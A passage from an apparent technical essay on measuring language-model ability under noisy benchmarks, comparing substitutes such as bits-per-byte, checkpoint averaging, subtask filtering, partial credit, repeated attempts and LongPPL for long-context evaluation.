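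BoolQ is more worrying because its ratio rose to 64.8, one of the highest in the study, but decision accuracy reached only 62%. The models differed clearly and consistently, but their ranking at 150M didn't match their ranking at 1B. Perhaps the loss on "yes" or "no" depends largely on how often a model produces either word. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, decision accuracy fell from 65% to 55%.

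Bits-per-byte also requires a reference answer and access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't provide for some commercial models. It scores only the reference answer, so a model that would write a different but equally correct program gets no credit for it.

### Averaging checkpoints

A remedy that takes less compute is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. If the errors in those scores were independent, averaging five would cut the noise by more than half. This needs no extra training, but the developer has to save the checkpoints and run the benchmark on all five.

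Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models. This raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 tasks from 62% to 77% with the usual scores, but only from 69% to 71% with bits-per-byte. So averaging helps much more when the measure is noisy.

The gains from averaging were mostly below one point on single tasks, and the results on several tasks got slightly worse. For the maths and programming tasks, the decision accuracies are identical with and without averaging, probably because the small models had only one scored checkpoint. We therefore don't know how much averaging helps on the tasks that these models mostly fail, though it can't help if every checkpoint scores zero.

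In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the checkpoints' parameters instead of their scores, then test the single merged model. They trained a 1.2B model on 32k-token texts and merged its four most recent checkpoints at regular intervals. The merged models' RULER scores fluctuated less than those of the raw checkpoints and were generally higher. Merging requires only one evaluation, so it suits long inputs, where each evaluation takes a lot of compute. But the score applies to the merged model, so a developer who reports it should also release that model or continue to use it.

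### Keeping only the most informative subtasks

Many benchmarks average dozens of subtasks, some of which add more noise than signal. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU by their signal-to-noise ratio. Together, the top 16 had a higher ratio than the full exam, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On AutoBencher, a large set of questions written by a language model, using only the best six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

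They suggest that subtasks with low ratios may be of low quality. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence. The gain in decision accuracy may also be somewhat inflated, since they used the same models to choose the subtasks and to test them.

Filtering takes no extra compute and saves tokens, but it changes what the score means. Sixteen MMLU subjects may be a good basis for choosing training data, but they don't cover all the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. In a long-context benchmark, filtering for weak models would tend to keep simple retrieval and drop the tasks that need reasoning, because weak models differ most on tasks that some of them can do.

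### Partial credit

Partial credit can distinguish between models that rarely get an answer completely right. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for most of its 1,500 items, which have contexts of 8k to 256k tokens. When a model has to put events in order, for example, its score is the share of pairs in the right order. When it has to list every contradiction in a document, it gets credit for the ones it finds and loses some for false alarms.

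They ran each item three times and reported both the average mark and Pass@3, the share of items on which at least one of the three answers was completely correct. On the items they label Extreme, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average mark of 50.8 but a Pass@3 of only 10.7%. Someone who saw only the average might think that the model could do half of these items, when it almost never got one fully right. (The low Pass@3 is partly a result of how they chose the items. An item counts as Extreme if at most one of five strong models can solve it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the five.)

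Partial credit also raises the score a model can get by guessing, since a random ordering gets about half the pairs right. This seems to affect the weakest models' results. Llama 3.2 3B scored 16.6 on Extreme items, 10.4 on Moderate ones and 18.5 on Easy ones. The model probably wasn't better at the Extreme items than at the Moderate ones. More likely, much of its score comes from marks that require little understanding, and more of these marks are available on the Extreme items. A developer who uses partial credit should therefore run a guessing program through the same scorer, as with any other lenient rule.

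### Several attempts at each item

A model that solves an item 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 25 attempts. For a model that solves it 4% of the time, the chance is 64%. Repeated attempts can therefore raise scores that would otherwise be near zero.

Suppose these two models take a 100-item test on which every item is equally hard for them. With one attempt per item, the gap between them is 0.8 standard errors. With 25 attempts, it is about 3.5 standard errors if we count the items solved at least once, and about 4.2 if we average all the attempts. Most of the increase comes from the extra attempts, but averaging also separates the models more clearly than counting solved items in this case.

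Extra attempts help most in this case, because success on every item is a matter of luck. They help less when a model tends to solve the same items each time, as on the programming benchmark we saw earlier.

Counting items solved at least once is also a bad idea when the model can guess. On four-option questions, three random guesses include the right answer 58% of the time. The number of attempts must be the same at every length. If a model's success rate on each item falls from 50% to 10%, it retains 20% of its accuracy but 31% of its Pass@3, so retention figures based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable.

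The main obstacle with long inputs is the amount of computation. Making 25 attempts at each of 100 items of 128k tokens means processing 320 million tokens, unless the software can process each input once and reuse the result.

### Easier versions of the task

Sometimes a model fails a task because of the format. Heineman and colleagues found that their models of up to 1B parameters scored at chance when they had to choose a lettered option. They therefore also tried counting the option whose text the model gave the highest probability as its answer. This makes the question easier to answer without changing its subject.

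A developer can also make the task easier by asking for one fact instead of four or by removing distractors. When Qiao and colleagues tracked RULER scores through training, most of the improvement came from retrieval subtasks of intermediate difficulty. Items of this difficulty are therefore worth looking for, and a developer can find them with a small pilot.

Unlike bits-per-byte, an easier task gives a score for something the model can do. If the base score is above the minimum, the developer can also calculate retention. But the result applies only to the easier task. If a model that keeps 90% of its ability to find one fact later learns to combine four, it may still lose most of that new ability.

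### Do short tests predict long-context results?

None of the 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* tests long inputs, so its results don't show that bits-per-byte on short tasks can guide decisions about long context. *Cracks in the Foundation* suggests that it often can't. The study trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, first on 140 billion tokens of ordinary text and then on 10 billion tokens of longer texts to extend their context windows. The models differed in four main features, such as whether most layers could attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens. All four features appear in well-known models.

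The final scores on HELMET at 32k tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The table shows how much of this variation each measurement accounted for.

| Measurement | R² with HELMET at 32k |
|---|---|
| Training loss during context extension | 0.06 |
| Bits-per-byte on 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Training loss before extension | 0.29 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, the best of 11 samples | 0.39 |
| Number of harmful design features | 0.67 |

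With 26 models, an unrelated measurement would have an R² above 0.15 about one time in twenty, so the measurements in the first two rows are close to useless as predictors. Even the loss on long texts did not predict how well the models would use them. A count of each model's features, out of the four, was a better predictor than any of the short-context measurements.

This result may not generalise far, for two reasons. The models had very similar short-context scores, and scores that barely vary can't predict much. Short-context scores would probably be more informative among models with a wider range of abilities. The study also held the training data fixed, so it is evidence about choosing a model's design. Short tests might work better for choosing between data sets.

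A more reliable option is to run the whole process at small scale. *Cracks in the Foundation* found that extending a model's context early in training revealed most of the differences between designs. Two designs ranked in the same order whether the researchers extended them after 140 billion, 280 billion or 2 trillion tokens of training. Longer extension didn't remove the differences. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension than the Llama design did after 1 billion.

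This takes far more resources than a short benchmark, and small gaps between models could still be due to chance. Changing only the random starting values moved long-context results by an average of 7.7% of the range between models, and by up to 17%. On HELMET, that would be about 2 points on average and 4.5 at most.

### Perplexity on tokens that need distant text

Another substitute is to measure loss on long texts but ignore the tokens that a model can predict from nearby words. Researchers usually report this loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

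Ordinary perplexity only sometimes predicts how well models handle long texts. *Giraffe* (2023) found that models' accuracy at retrieving facts fell steeply as the input grew while their perplexity hardly changed, and that the two measures ranked the models differently. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which perplexity tracked long-context scores across versions of the same Llama 2 model extended by several methods. These results are compatible because differences in general language ability affect perplexity less when all the models start from the same one.

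Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, proposed LongPPL, which uses only the tokens that depend on distant text. In the version that Qiao and colleagues use, the calculation works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, the reference model, predicts every token in a long text twice, once with the full text before it and once with only a local chunk of about 4,000 tokens.
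2. A token counts as a key token if its loss with the full text is below 2 and at least 2 lower than with the local chunk. The full text must therefore give the token a probability above 13.5%, and make it over seven times as likely as the local chunk does.
3. The model under test predicts the same text, and its LongPPL is its perplexity on the key tokens alone.

Texts with few key tokens give erratic results. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips any text with fewer than ten.

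Across the 26 models in *Cracks in the Foundation*, LongPPL predicts HELMET scores at 32k much better than training loss does, with an R² of 0.65 calculated from the published scores. But part of this correlation comes from whether most of a model's layers see only nearby text. The 15 models with this design all have a LongPPL above 4.2, and the other 11 are all below 3.9. The R² is 0.60 within the first group and 0.38 within the second. One model in the first group has the third-best HELMET score, 53.7, despite a worse LongPPL than every model in the second group. LongPPL is therefore safer for comparing models of the same design. It also has to be measured after context extension, so it can't replace that step.

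For a single model, LongPPL can help a developer decide whether to continue training. Qiao and colleagues fitted a curve to the first sixth of their 1.2B model's long-context training, and it predicted LongPPL reasonably well for the rest. RULER scores rose over the same period. This joint improvement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison between models would be, because almost any two measures of a model will improve together during training.

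LongPPL probably measures retrieval better than reasoning. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3B model on documents with many key tokens. The model scored about 84 on HELMET recall at 128k, compared with about 63 after training on random long documents. The key-token documents did not consistently improve results on RULER's tests of aggregation and of following a variable through several steps. This evidence is indirect because the experiment was about choosing training documents. It fits the definition of key tokens, though, since a token often becomes much easier to predict because the same name or phrase appeared earlier in the text.

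### What a substitute can support

A lower loss is a reason to choose one training recipe over another, but it is not evidence that either model can do the task. Heineman and colleagues found that even a close prediction of loss can lead to a poor prediction of accuracy. They first predicted a 13B model's loss on each benchmark, measured in bits-per-byte, and then converted it to accuracy. On GSM-Symbolic, they predicted the loss to within 5%, but their accuracy forecast was off by 40 percentage points. On Minerva MATH 500, the errors were 0.7% for loss and 17 percentage points for accuracy.

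The same limit applies to claims about length. A developer could measure bits-per-byte on the correct answers at 2k and 128k tokens and report the difference. This would show whether the longer input made the correct answer less likely, even for a model that never gives it. This use of the measure seems promising, though it still needs testing against accuracy. However, the difference would not measure retention, because the model cannot do the task even at 2k.

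Decision accuracy counts every pair of recipes equally, including pairs with a wide performance gap, which are easy to rank correctly. A developer choosing between the two best recipes usually faces a close pair, where mistakes are more common but matter less.

A substitute is therefore worth testing on finished models before a developer relies on it. The developer can take early checkpoints of several models whose final accuracy on the real long-context task is known, and count how many pairs of models the substitute ranks correctly. With ten models, guessing would get 50% of pairs right with a standard error of about 12 points, so a result of 65% would be no reason to trust the substitute. If a substitute passes, the developer can report which of two recipes gives a lower loss on the task's correct answers, along with both models' accuracy, even if it is zero.
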